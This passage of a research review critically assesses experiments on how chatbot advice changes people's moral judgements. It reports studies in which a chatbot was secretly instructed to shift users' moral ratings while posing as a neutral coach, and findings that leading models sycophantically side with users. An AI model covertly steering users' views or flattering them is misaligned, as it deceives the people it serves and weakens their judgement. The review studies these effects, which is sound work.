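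They also rated the egoistic advice as much worse than the altruistic advice, at 39 against 79 out of 100. But nobody in Study 1 judged the dilemmas without advice, so the whole effect may have come from the altruistic advice. The study therefore can't show that people followed advice they thought was bad.

Study 2 fixed this by asking 490 people for their judgement before and after the advice. They thought they were helping to test a new system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. After giving their first answers, they typed in two questions about problems someone might face. AdviceAI gave half of them sensible replies. For the other half, Landes and colleagues had instructed it to give advice that looked useful but was not. When one person asked about teammates not doing their share of the work, for example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three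 varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the good version at 38 and the bad version at −33.

Everyone then saw one of the original dilemmas again, with the competent advice from Study 1 presented as AdviceAI's. Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale, and egoistic advice produced a larger change (22.2 points) than altruistic advice (14.8). The bad version's earlier nonsense did not weaken its influence. In the statistical model, the gap between the effects of egoistic and altruistic advice was about 24 points for the good version and 29 for the bad one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

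The figure of 18.5 counts movement in any direction, so it includes people who moved away from the advice and people who put the slider in a slightly different place the second time. The model's estimates of net movement are about 18 points towards the egoistic option after egoistic advice, but only 6 to 11 points towards the altruistic option after altruistic advice.

Something other than a weakness for selfish advice may explain this. When Landes and colleagues repeated the design in Study 3, people's first answers averaged about 25 on the altruistic side. From there, someone can move 25 points further toward altruism but 75 points toward selfishness. People may also have heard the case for keeping promises more often than the case for breaking one to an uncle.

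The choice of dilemmas probably made the effects larger than they would be for a typical everyday question. In Study 1, advice credited to ChatGPT had a detectable effect in only three of the six dilemmas. Landes and colleagues used two of these three in Study 2, which made practical sense because testing the others would have taken many more participants. In general, AI advice probably shifts everyday moral judgements by less than 18 points.

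### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Study 3 tested whether the reasons in the advice mattered. This time all 663 participants dealt with the good version of AdviceAI, and all of them got egoistic advice. Only the justification varied:

| Justification | Content in the laptop dilemma | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good reasons | The extra money would be useful and the uncle would understand | About 10 points towards the egoistic option |
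| No reasons | A recommendation to sell for more, then a restatement of the dilemma to match the length | 6.9 points towards the egoistic option |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200 | 6.9 points towards the altruistic option |

The figure of 10 points follows from the reported averages, which were shifts of 8.4 points for the first two groups together and 6.9 for the group without reasons. That difference was not statistically significant, but the difference between no reasons and absurd reasons was. Advice with absurd reasons pushed people away from what it recommended. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this effect and advise caution about it.

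They use these results to decide between two accounts of why advice works. On one account, people see for themselves that the reasons are good. On the other, they defer to the adviser. Landes and colleagues looked for two signs of deference:

- *Advice works better when people think well of the adviser.* Studies 1 and 2 found no evidence of this.
- *A bare recommendation works as well as one with reasons.* Study 3 did find this, at least within the precision of the experiment.

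The first result counts against the idea that people defer to AI as they would to a physicist with a good reputation, and the second counts against the idea that its reasons persuade them. Landes and colleagues reconcile the two results by proposing that people decide whether to defer separately for each piece of advice. They quickly check the advice for obvious faults and follow it if it "seems good enough". Advice that mentions sentient laptops fails this check, but a recommendation given without reasons passes. A programmer in a hurry might treat generated code the same way.

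This is a reasonable guess, but Study 3 does not establish it, for three reasons.

First, the experiment was not very sensitive to the effect of good reasons. Landes and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation between groups' final answers. On this scale that is more than 8 points, about as much as the whole effect of the advice. They also analysed each person's change, which is more sensitive, but good reasons could still have added two or three points without the study detecting it. That would be a sizeable share of the advice's whole effect.

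Second, the advice without reasons may have influenced people through its wording. Its restatement of the dilemma described the uncle's offer as a proposed "financial transaction" and the online sale as a "new opportunity". These terms might make people care less about the promise, whether or not they defer to the advice. A fourth group, given the restatement but no recommendation, would have shown how much of the 6.9 points came from the wording.

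The third problem is the most serious. People do not need an AI to explain why $300 is better than $200. A bare recommendation to take the money may have been enough to make them think of that reason themselves and give it more weight. If so, they were responding to a reason even though the advice did not include one. In the terms of the reply to Hills described earlier, they used the verdict as a starting point. The experiment would test deference better if the good reason were one that people were unlikely to think of, like the friend across the road whom the daughter had overlooked. If a bare recommendation still worked as well as one that mentioned the friend, the result would be hard to explain without deference.

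Participants' accounts of their own thinking do not settle the question. Those who saw good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink, although their answers had shifted no more than chance could explain. Most participants denied that AdviceAI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer. They may have been wrong about this, as Krügel's participants were about how they would have judged without advice.

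### A machine's voice against a human majority

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, reach a different conclusion about reasons. The researchers, from a neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which participants hear a unanimous group answer before giving their own answers. The 165 participants, in four groups, rated actions in 18 trolley-type dilemmas. A control group answered with no outside influence. A second group answered on a video call with six other people, who were secretly working for the researchers and all gave the same scripted answers. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, but a staff member was playing recordings. In one group the voice gave only its answer, and in the other it added a sentence or two about an ethical principle.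 On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people accept.

Venerina and colleagues scored each person's distance from a set of "predicted" answers and treated a small distance as a sign of conformity. The average distance was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. The AI with reasons differed from the AI without reasons by 0.80 standard deviations, and the human majority differed from it by 0.83, both large effects by the usual standard. The AI with reasons and the human majority did not differ significantly (0.22 standard deviations). Venerina and colleagues infer that an AI that explains itself influences people about as much as a human majority does. However, with only about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two.

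A bigger problem is that the paper's description of the index does not make sense. It says that the predicted answers came from the control group, but the scripted answers were supposed to contradict the control group's. People who conformed should therefore have ended up far from the predicted answers. Either the description is wrong or the results mean the opposite of what the paper concludes. The paper also describes the scripted answers as deontological in one place but later concludes that the AI's reasoning moved people towards utilitarian answers, so it is unclear which kind of answer the AI gave. And it reports no test comparing either AI group's judgements with the control group's, which is needed to show that the AI influenced anyone. For now, the safest reading is that adding reasons to the AI's answers substantially changed how people answered, but the direction of the change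 is uncertain.

People in all the groups gave each answer twice, once aloud and once on a private form. The spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time in the group that faced a human majority, 2.6% in the group whose AI gave reasons, and 0.8% in the group whose AI gave none. Venerina and colleagues take this to mean that the human majority produced only outward agreement, while the AI with reasons changed people's minds. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second doesn't follow, because people have little reason to pretend to agree with a machine. One participant said in an interview that a crowd might judge them but an AI could do nothing to them. Someone the AI hadn't influenced at all would also have given the same answer aloud and in writing.

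The "good enough" check that Landes and colleagues propose may explain why reasons increased the AI's influence here, if they did, but not in the other two experiments. Taking $300 for a laptop is normal, so people have little reason to question a recommendation to do it, even one without an explanation. Venerina's AI kept giving answers that most people would find wrong. Without an explanation, participants concluded that the machine was badly trained, and one called it "a soulless machine". A reference to an ethical principle may have made the same answers seem thought through. Reasons would then matter most when the advice is surprising, because they stop people from dismissing it. This is only a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways. For instance, Landes and colleagues made sure that the advice with and without reasons was of similar length, and Venerina and colleagues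 apparently did not.

### Distrusted advisers still influence people

Several experiments have found that people say they distrust AI on moral questions and then let it influence them. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, measured this distrust using dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. They divided 642 people into three groups. Those who saw only the dilemmas preferred a human expert to ChatGPT in 72.6% of choices. The share preferring the human was 53.2% among those who could also read the columnist's and GPT-4's advice with labels, and 46.3% among those who could read it without labels. The results show that much of the distrust concerned AI advice in the abstract and was weaker when people could read the advice. They don't show that anyone's moral views changed, because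 participants were choosing the more useful advice for somebody else's problem.

For *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues at Kobe University had 56 younger and 74 older adults judge the switch and footbridge dilemmas, then showed each of them a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against their answer. In the switch dilemma 32% of people changed sides, and in the footbridge dilemma 37% did. Those who had found the decision difficult were more likely to change in both dilemmas, and those who had felt unsure of their answer were more likely to change in the switch dilemma. Neither general trust in AI nor previous chatbot use made a detectable difference. According to Tamura and colleagues, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024) similarly reported that people who were less confident in their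 own decisions were more open to the chatbot's advice, and that trust did not explain how much they relied on it.

The Kobe study had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to ChatGPT. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, one rating in seven switched sides without any advice. Tamura and colleagues point out that a human's counterargument might have worked just as well. The older group was somewhat more likely to change sides than the younger one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Any effect of age would also be hard to separate from unfamiliarity with chatbots, since only 12% of the older group had ever used one, compared with 84% of the younger group.

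*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distrust matters more when people know their adviser well. In the study, 62 US military cadets spent three months of a course working with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a war. After their adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Some of the cadets with a robot were scathing about it, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Wolff's four-study dissertation also found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers.

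People can think that ChatGPT is a poor moral guide and still find that it has a point about the laptop, perhaps because these are different judgements. To say whether they trust an adviser, they have to consider it in general, including the cases where it might go wrong, whereas to judge a particular recommendation they only have to decide whether it sounds right. If this explanation is right, telling people that their advice comes from an AI will not do much to protect them, as Krügel and colleagues argued in 2023. Surveys in which people say they distrust AI are poor evidence that it doesn't affect them. Distrust may still matter because it can stop people from asking an AI at all. None of these experiments could detect that, since the researchers supplied the advice whether or not anyone wanted it.

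### What one changed answer can show

In the experiments by Krügel and Landes, participants read randomly assigned advice, so they can show that the advice caused the difference in answers. But the experiments measured only verdicts on hypothetical cases, usually within minutes of reading the advice. In Landes's Study 3, the average answer among people who read advice with good reasons or no reasons moved from 25 to 17 on a scale where 0 is the midpoint, so it still favoured keeping the promise, but less firmly.

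Changes like this can be easy to undo. After the cadets had answered for the second time, their adviser recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 who had changed their answers after the first recommendation, 28 changed them again, and 16 of these returned to their original answers. The two recommendations seem to have drawn these 16 cadets' attention to different considerations, rather than changing their values twice in one sitting. Changes that follow a whole conversation may last longer, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that were still present after two weeks.

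A single answer also cannot show whether someone now weighs values differently. A person who decides to sell the laptop online may now care less about promises, or may now think this uncle wouldn't mind. None of the experiments described here followed the advice with a series of new dilemmas about promises, so they offer little evidence about whether it changed people's values. One session is also too short to reveal any loss of skill.

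Some participants may have changed their answers because they felt they were expected to. In the Kobe study, an experimenter reminded people in person of their first answer, played them a video of an AI arguing against it, had them read the argument aloud and then asked again. This put pressure on them to change their answer. Krügel and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for a judgement only once, and they still found large effects, so this pressure cannot be the whole explanation. But it could have inflated the results of studies that asked the same question before and after the advice.

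We also cannot tell from the size of these effects which way real chatbots are shifting people's judgements. Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o write advice for both sides, and half the participants in Study 2 got the argument for breaking a promise. If the chatbots people actually use nearly always recommend keeping promises, half of the results concern egoistic advice that few people will ever receive. The advice in these experiments was either scripted or written by models no newer than GPT-4o, and current models may give better reasons. Participants also could not reply to the advice, whereas people talking to a chatbot can.

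## Rule-based and outcome-based advice

Chatbots would make their users more utilitarian only if they recommended utilitarian options more often than people already choose them, and if that advice changed people's judgements. The evidence so far is mostly against the first condition and mixed on the second. But people expect utilitarian advice from an AI, which may partly explain the common worry that AI advice will make people more calculating and readier to break a promise or a prohibition whenever doing so seems to produce a better outcome.

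### What people expect from an AI adviser

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) asked 1,008 people in the UK to judge two dilemmas and then read an adviser's recommendation on each. Some participants read that the advisers were human experts, others that they were AI systems. In one kind of dilemma, killing someone was the means of saving the rest, such as smothering a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding the people hiding with it. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. Utilitarian advisers appealed to the greater good, while the others said killing people is just wrong.

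Participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI, when someone was killed as a means to an end. They trusted utilitarian advisers more when the death was a side effect, as might be expected given that 70% of participants favoured the utilitarian option in those cases, compared with 42% in the others. Once Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, participants trusted the non-utilitarian advisers more in both kinds of dilemma.

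Participants who agreed with a human adviser on one problem tended to expect to agree with that adviser again on a different problem, but those who agreed with an AI were less inclined to expect this.

A second study, with 1,030 people, also measured how surprising participants found the advice. Utilitarian advice was less surprising from an AI than from a human, and non-utilitarian advice was more surprising. This is only an indirect measure of expectations, but it fits the idea that people think of machines as utilitarian. Endorsing a killing also reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers, after accounting for agreement. People seem to hold a willingness to sacrifice someone against a person, but regard it as fairly normal in a machine. So although people distrust both AI advisers and advisers who recommend killing, an AI that recommends killing loses less trust than the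 two effects added together would suggest. Myers and Everett suggest that AI might be useful here because it could raise an option that a human adviser would be reluctant to mention.

How an AI presents its advice may matter too. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with chatbots that sounded either warm or competent. When the stakes were high, people credited the competent-sounding one with more moral agency, particularly if it gave a utilitarian recommendation.

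In Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models. They guessed whether a person or a model had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and overall they did not prefer either source. They agreed less with justifications that used the language of costs and benefits, and less with those they believed an AI had written.

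The second result is hard to interpret when participants guessed for themselves whether the advice came from a machine. They may have agreed less because they suspected a machine, or they may have suspected a machine because they disliked what they read. The two results could also be connected if people who expect machines to be utilitarian take talk of costs and benefits as a sign that a machine wrote the advice. Either way, an adviser that explains its reasoning in terms of costs and benefits seems to start at a disadvantage. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because people often follow advice from AI systems they say they distrust.

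### What models recommend

The language models researchers have tested are less utilitarian than people expect. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) collected answers to moral scenarios from people and language models, and found that both tended to reject the utilitarian option in complex dilemmas. The models were more sensitive than people to personal framing, roughly whether the person deciding would do the harm directly.

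*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were participants. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group, the models were more altruistic than people. In dilemmas that set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning they usually favoured doing nothing over acting.

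A second study, with 490 participants, found the omission bias again. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change the advice even when the physical action stayed the same. A daughter might get a no whether she asked "Should I keep my father at home?" or "Should I move him into a care home?"

The omission bias differs from a preference for rules, although in the footbridge dilemma doing nothing also obeys the rule against killing. The daughter's promise to her father shows the difference. If he still lives in his own house, a model that favours inaction will lean towards leaving him there, and she will keep her promise. If he has already moved to a care home and begs to come back, the same model will lean towards leaving him in the home, and she will break it. Favouring the user's current situation in this way is a different influence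 from making people more deontological, but an experiment based on the footbridge dilemma could not distinguish the two.

*Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which researchers asked several chatbots to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, without the option of doing nothing. The patients differed in age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits. The researchers compared the chatbots' choices with those made in earlier studies by hundreds of people without specified medical training. People balanced several considerations, while the models often focused mainly on one, such as drinking. In some versions, the models could also choose to flip a coin. People often chose this kind of option, but the models almost never did.

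Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, interprets the coin flips as indecision. Some may have been, but a coin flip is also a way to treat two people as equals when both have a claim to the same thing. A model that never flips a coin may therefore have either of two faults: overconfidence, or giving little weight to equal chances. The fixation on drinking is also ambiguous. A utilitarian might pass over a heavy drinker because the kidney would do less good, while a non-utilitarian might do so because they think drinkers deserve less. The choices alone don't show which reasoning a model's answer resembles, so the study is better evidence that models weigh patients differently from how people do than that they lean towards rule-based or outcome-based ethics.

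Models also match human opinion most closely where people hardly need advice. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 real-life dilemmas. The models reproduced human judgements when most people agreed, but did much worse as disagreement grew. Those contested questions are where a chatbot used by millions could shift opinion towards one side.

All of these tendencies could change when a company trains a new model. GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4o already lacked the bias towards "no" that the others had. The kidney study is more recent, but Fetzer refers only to "leading large language models" and does not name them, so we can't be confident which way the newest chatbots lean. The measurements are still evidence against the assumption that an AI will recommend the utilitarian option because it is a machine.

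### Which advice changes people's answers

Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Regensburg, tested both kinds of advice in four studies. Wolff concludes that deontological and altruistic advice is generally more persuasive than utilitarian and egoistic advice, whether it comes from an AI or a human. The results are less uniform than that:

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
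| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,168, mostly German students | AI advice against no advice, in eight dilemmas | Deontological advice multiplied the odds of a deontological choice by 1.75, and utilitarian advice by 0.98 |
| 2 | 754 | AI advice against no advice, in 20 everyday conflicts | Egoistic advice multiplied the odds of an egoistic choice by 1.65, and altruistic advice by 0.75 |
| 3 | 361 | An AI and a human both giving utilitarian advice, against both giving deontological advice | The odds of a utilitarian choice were 8.39 times as high after utilitarian advice |
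| 4 | 358 | AI advice that opposed a person's first choice, in two sacrificial dilemmas | People abandoned 6 of 36 utilitarian choices and 7 of 94 deontological ones |

Under Wolff's statistical model for Study 1, a typical participant facing a typical dilemma had about a 42% chance of choosing the deontological option without advice. With advice from an AI, the chance rose to about 56% if the advice was deontological and stayed at about 42% if it was utilitarian. Advice from a human expert had nearly the same effects, with odds ratios for choosing the deontological option of 1.78 after deontological advice and 1.09 after utilitarian advice. Odds are the chance that someone makes a choice divided by the chance that they don't, and an odds ratio of 1 corresponds to no change in the odds.

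This is the best evidence that rule-based advice works and outcome-based advice does not. But the conclusion about utilitarian advice depends heavily on the comparison with the group that got no advice. Reading any advice might make people more cautious about harming someone, in addition to the effect of the particular arguments they read. Both effects would then make readers of deontological advice less willing to cause harm, while for readers of utilitarian advice the two would cancel out. Study 1 would have produced the same results even if utilitarian arguments influenced people as much as deontological ones. Adding a group that read a neutral text about the dilemma would help distinguish these explanations.

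Wolff also classed two of the eight dilemmas as non-moral, one about taking a train or a bus and the other about a scenic route. Wolff still counted one answer to each as deontological and the other as utilitarian, so a quarter of the dilemmas don't measure whether people would break a moral rule to do more good.

Wolff suggests that the explanations in the advice may have made the utilitarian advice less persuasive by drawing attention to the harm involved in the sacrifice. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because Study 1 did not include advice without explanations. The results also do not directly conflict with the large effects that Krügel and colleagues found, because they compared advice for the sacrifice with advice against it, and either could have produced most of the difference.

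In Study 3, participants saw advice from an AI and a human together, and the two sometimes disagreed. When both gave utilitarian advice, people were far more likely to choose the utilitarian option than when both gave deontological advice (odds ratio 8.39), though the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2 to 34). This study also had no group without advice, so the difference could come from the utilitarian advice, the deontological advice or both. When the advisers disagreed, neither had detectably more influence than the other.

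Other evidence suggests that utilitarian advice can persuade people. It swayed nearly half of the military cadets who had a robot adviser, but they knew their adviser well and were making judgements about war, where weighing lives against each other is part of a soldier's job.

#### Selfish advice

The everyday conflicts in Study 2 were between self-interest and the interests of others, so they do not test rules against outcomes. Wolff reports that people followed altruistic advice more often than egoistic advice, but this difference alone does not show that altruistic advice is more persuasive. Most people chose the altruistic option without any advice, so most people given altruistic advice would have appeared to follow it even if they had ignored it.

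Compared with no advice, egoistic advice from an AI raised the odds of an egoistic choice by 65%, and altruistic advice from an AI raised the odds of an altruistic choice by about a third. When Wolff excluded people who had taken part twice, the effect of the AI's altruistic advice fell just short of statistical significance, while the effect of its egoistic advice was slightly larger. Egoistic advice also had the larger effect in the experiments by Landes and colleagues. With human advisers, however, altruistic advice had the larger effect, so the difference deserves little weight. Still, Study 2 provides no evidence that people are protected against selfish advice from an AI.

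#### Changing a decision already made

In Study 4, people made a choice, read advice for or against it, and answered again. Wolff found that opposing advice changed utilitarian choices more often than deontological ones. Nearly all of this difference comes from the footbridge dilemma, where 10 of the 31 people who would have pushed the man changed sides after reading deontological advice, compared with 5 of the 103 who would not have pushed him and then read utilitarian advice. These figures combine AI and human advisers. In the other sacrificial dilemma, about 13% of each group changed sides (7 of 52 and 12 of 91).

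The dissertation also gives an odds ratio of 239 for utilitarian choices that met with opposing advice, relative to deontological choices that met with support. Wolff warns that this figure reflects how rarely anyone switched and does not indicate a large effect. The raw counts are a much better guide, but they include only 13 changes of mind among people who got the AI's advice, which is too few to say much about AI in particular.

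Another possible explanation is that people give up unpopular choices more easily, whether or not they are utilitarian. Most people would not push the man, and those who would may know that their view is unusual and hold it less firmly. The everyday dilemmas in Study 4 fit this explanation. After opposing advice, people abandoned the less popular egoistic choice in 31 of 105 cases, compared with 20 of 187 for the altruistic choice. Repeating the study with Myers and Everett's poison gas dilemma, in which most people favour the utilitarian option, would test this explanation. If it is right, utilitarian advice should change more minds than deontological advice in that dilemma.

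Wolff argues that the advice also moved people's ratings on a sliding scale towards it, even when they did not change sides. The reported averages cannot show this, because they cover only cases in which the advice opposed the participant's first choice. Everyone who read utilitarian advice had therefore started on the deontological side, and everyone who read deontological advice had started on the utilitarian side. The two groups' ratings would be expected to differ even if the advice had no effect. Showing a shift would require participants to use the sliding scale before the advice as well as after it.

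In the sacrificial dilemmas, people rated human advisers as more helpful than AI advisers when the advice was deontological, but not when it was utilitarian. This does match the findings on trust, because recommending a sacrifice again seems to lower people's opinion of a human adviser more than their opinion of an AI adviser.

### What sacrificial dilemmas leave out

Even if better experiments confirmed that AI advice makes people less willing to push the man off the bridge, those people might not have become less utilitarian, because a sacrificial dilemma covers only part of utilitarianism.

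Myers and Everett draw on a model that separates two ways in which utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality. One is instrumental harm, or harming an innocent person to bring about more good overall. The other is impartial beneficence, or giving everyone's interests equal weight, without favouring oneself, one's family or one's friends. Philosophers who accept one tend to accept the other, but among other people the two are only weakly related. People who endorse instrumental harm tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy and lower on empathic concern, while people who endorse impartial beneficence tend to show the opposite pattern.

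Someone who would push the stranger off the footbridge but would never give up a holiday to save lives abroad is therefore a poor example of a utilitarian. Someone who gives away most of their income but could not push anyone is arguably closer, although researchers using the footbridge dilemma would classify them as a deontologist.

Myers and Everett's second study included dilemmas about impartial beneficence. In one, a woman has planned to spend a week building houses for people in need, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. In another, a man must choose between a charity that prevents malaria and a fundraiser to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. In these cases, 22% of participants favoured the utilitarian option, compared with 45% in the cases about killing. Participants trusted the utilitarian advisers less, but this seems to have been because they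 disagreed with the advice. After accounting for agreement, Myers and Everett found no remaining loss of trust in advisers who recommended impartial beneficence, although those who recommended a killing were still trusted less.

If people turn against an adviser that recommends killing but only disagree with one that recommends the malaria charity, they may be more open to a good argument about the charity. None of Wolff's studies tested this, because their everyday conflicts were between self-interest and the interests of others, not between people close to us and strangers. A chatbot could persuade its users to send more money abroad and spend less time with their mothers without changing their views on killing. This would make them more utilitarian in a way that affects their lives, but experiments using trolley problems would not detect it.

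A refusal to push the man is also hard to interpret. It may come from a belief that people have a right not to be killed, from revulsion, from doubt that one body would stop a trolley, or from a general reluctance to intervene. Advice not to push could strengthen any of these. Wolff acknowledges that dilemmas about death and serious harm may have steered participants towards deontological answers, making it harder to see how people respond to utilitarian advice on other matters.

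A fairer test would use several kinds of conflict, and the utilitarian option would require action in some and inaction in others. The daughter's decision could provide three examples. Should she move her father against his wishes because he would be safer? Should she leave him in a home where he is doing well, although she promised to bring him back? Should she pay for the better home, or choose the cheaper one and give the difference to a charity that would save several lives? If advice changed only her first answer, it would be misleading to say that it had made her more or less utilitarian.

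There is little evidence so far that AI advice will spread utilitarian verdicts. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested leaned towards inaction, and utilitarian advice has not proved more persuasive than deontological advice. But people who worry about a more calculating society may instead fear that everyone will start to treat moral questions as problems of measurement. This worry about instrumental reasoning applies whichever verdict the AI recommends. A chatbot might advise the daughter to keep her promise and support this with a table of fall rates, monthly costs and a score for her father's happiness. She would reach the deontological verdict but might still come away thinking of a promise as one more item in a calculation.

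Wolff's studies could not detect such a change, because they recorded choices and ratings but not people's reasons. Some weeks after the advice, researchers could ask people to explain a new decision in their own words and count how often they mention promises, rights or what someone is owed. Even if chatbot advice had no such effect, officials might still give more weight to risk in their decisions when a computer gives them a score for a single outcome.

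## Experiments with whole conversations

In a conversation, people can object to a chatbot's advice, and the chatbot can adapt its next message to what they wrote. This might make it more persuasive, because it can answer their objections, or less persuasive, because it may adapt by agreeing with them. Researchers have found both effects, and the result seems to depend mostly on whether the chatbot was instructed to persuade them of a particular view.

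### A chatbot instructed to change moral ratings

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong asked 53 people, mostly students in their early twenties, to rate eight moderately immoral events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly, and in another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. After rating each event, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. The chatbot discussed the event itself in four of the conversations, while in the other four a different chatbot discussed something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the events a third time.

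The chatbot that discussed the events had hidden instructions to change people's ratings. If someone's first rating was above 5, it was to lower the rating by bringing up mitigating factors, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, it was to raise it by asking about foreseeable harm or better alternatives. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The instructions gave it the role of a neutral "ethics dialogue coach", and it was not to reveal which way it was pushing.

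| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chat about a neutral topic (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The ratings moved in the intended directions and did not move back, but some of this movement would probably have happened without the chatbot. A first rating reflects a person's settled view plus some chance influence, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading. People who rate an event 8 will therefore tend to rate it a little lower the next time, and people who rate it 2 a little higher. This is called regression to the mean, and the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings in the same direction, towards the middle of the scale.

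The flat average for the neutral chats doesn't rule this out, because it combines high ratings drifting down with low ratings drifting up. The study's overall measure, a "persuasion index", has the same weakness. It counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive after a persuasive chat, but only upward movement as positive after a neutral one. If someone's ratings drifted from 3 to 4 on one event and from 7 to 6 on another after neutral chats, the two changes would largely cancel out and the index would average about 0.10. The same drift after persuasive chats would score about 0.24.

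The supplement deals with the problem by splitting the events with neutral chats into those that people first rated above 5 and those they rated below 5. The immediate change in ratings was larger after persuasive chats than after neutral chats with similar starting points, both downwards (p = 0.045) and upwards (p = 0.008). The downward result is only just significant, but together the two results are decent evidence that five minutes of persuasive conversation changed people's ratings.

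The supplement's test of the two-week effect is much less convincing. It compares ratings just after the chat with ratings two weeks later. Over that time, high ratings fell if people had only chatted about a neutral topic (p = 0.005), while ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if the ratings after neutral chats were falling towards those the chatbot had lowered, the chatbot's effect was shrinking. The supplement does not include the comparison needed to measure the lasting effect, which is between the first and last ratings for persuasive and neutral chats that started at similar levels. The shift was still there after two weeks, but it is unknown how much of it was due to the chatbot.

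The claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks has even less support, because the ratings just after the chat and at follow-up did not differ significantly in either direction. The reported effect sizes are also inconsistent, with the largest given as 2.069 standard deviations in the abstract and 2.269 in the main text. Either figure would be imprecise with only 26 people in the stricter group, and the plain averages in the table are a better guide.

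Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and these ratings changed little. They did not fall significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency, and when it argued for strictness, they were significantly higher only after two weeks. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality, not punishment. Still, someone who had come to think better of the manager would presumably want to punish him less. The sample may have been too small to detect such a change, or people may have changed their immorality ratings without changing much else in how they saw the case.

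Two of the paper's other conclusions go beyond its evidence. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because they liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it. Teng and colleagues also suggest that AI's influence may last longer than other people's, because earlier research found that conformity to others' opinions fades within three days. But going along with a group is quite different from spending five minutes on the reasons for a view, and no human in this experiment tried to persuade anyone.

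### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a more common problem than secret instructions to change users' moral ratings, which few people's chatbots have. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper also tested the models on a set of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every poster in the set to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

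Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot had endorsed their actions in a dispute of their own rated themselves about one point more in the right than those whose chatbot had disapproved. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or do something else to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for repair, probably because people have usually thought about their own quarrels for longer than about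 a stranger's. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement.

People put more trust in the chatbots that took their side, rated their replies as better and were more inclined to use them again. Some described these chatbots as objective. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers attributed the same replies to either a person or an AI. Participants thought less of the replies when they believed an AI had written them, but were just as influenced by them. Experiments with single pieces of advice found the same.

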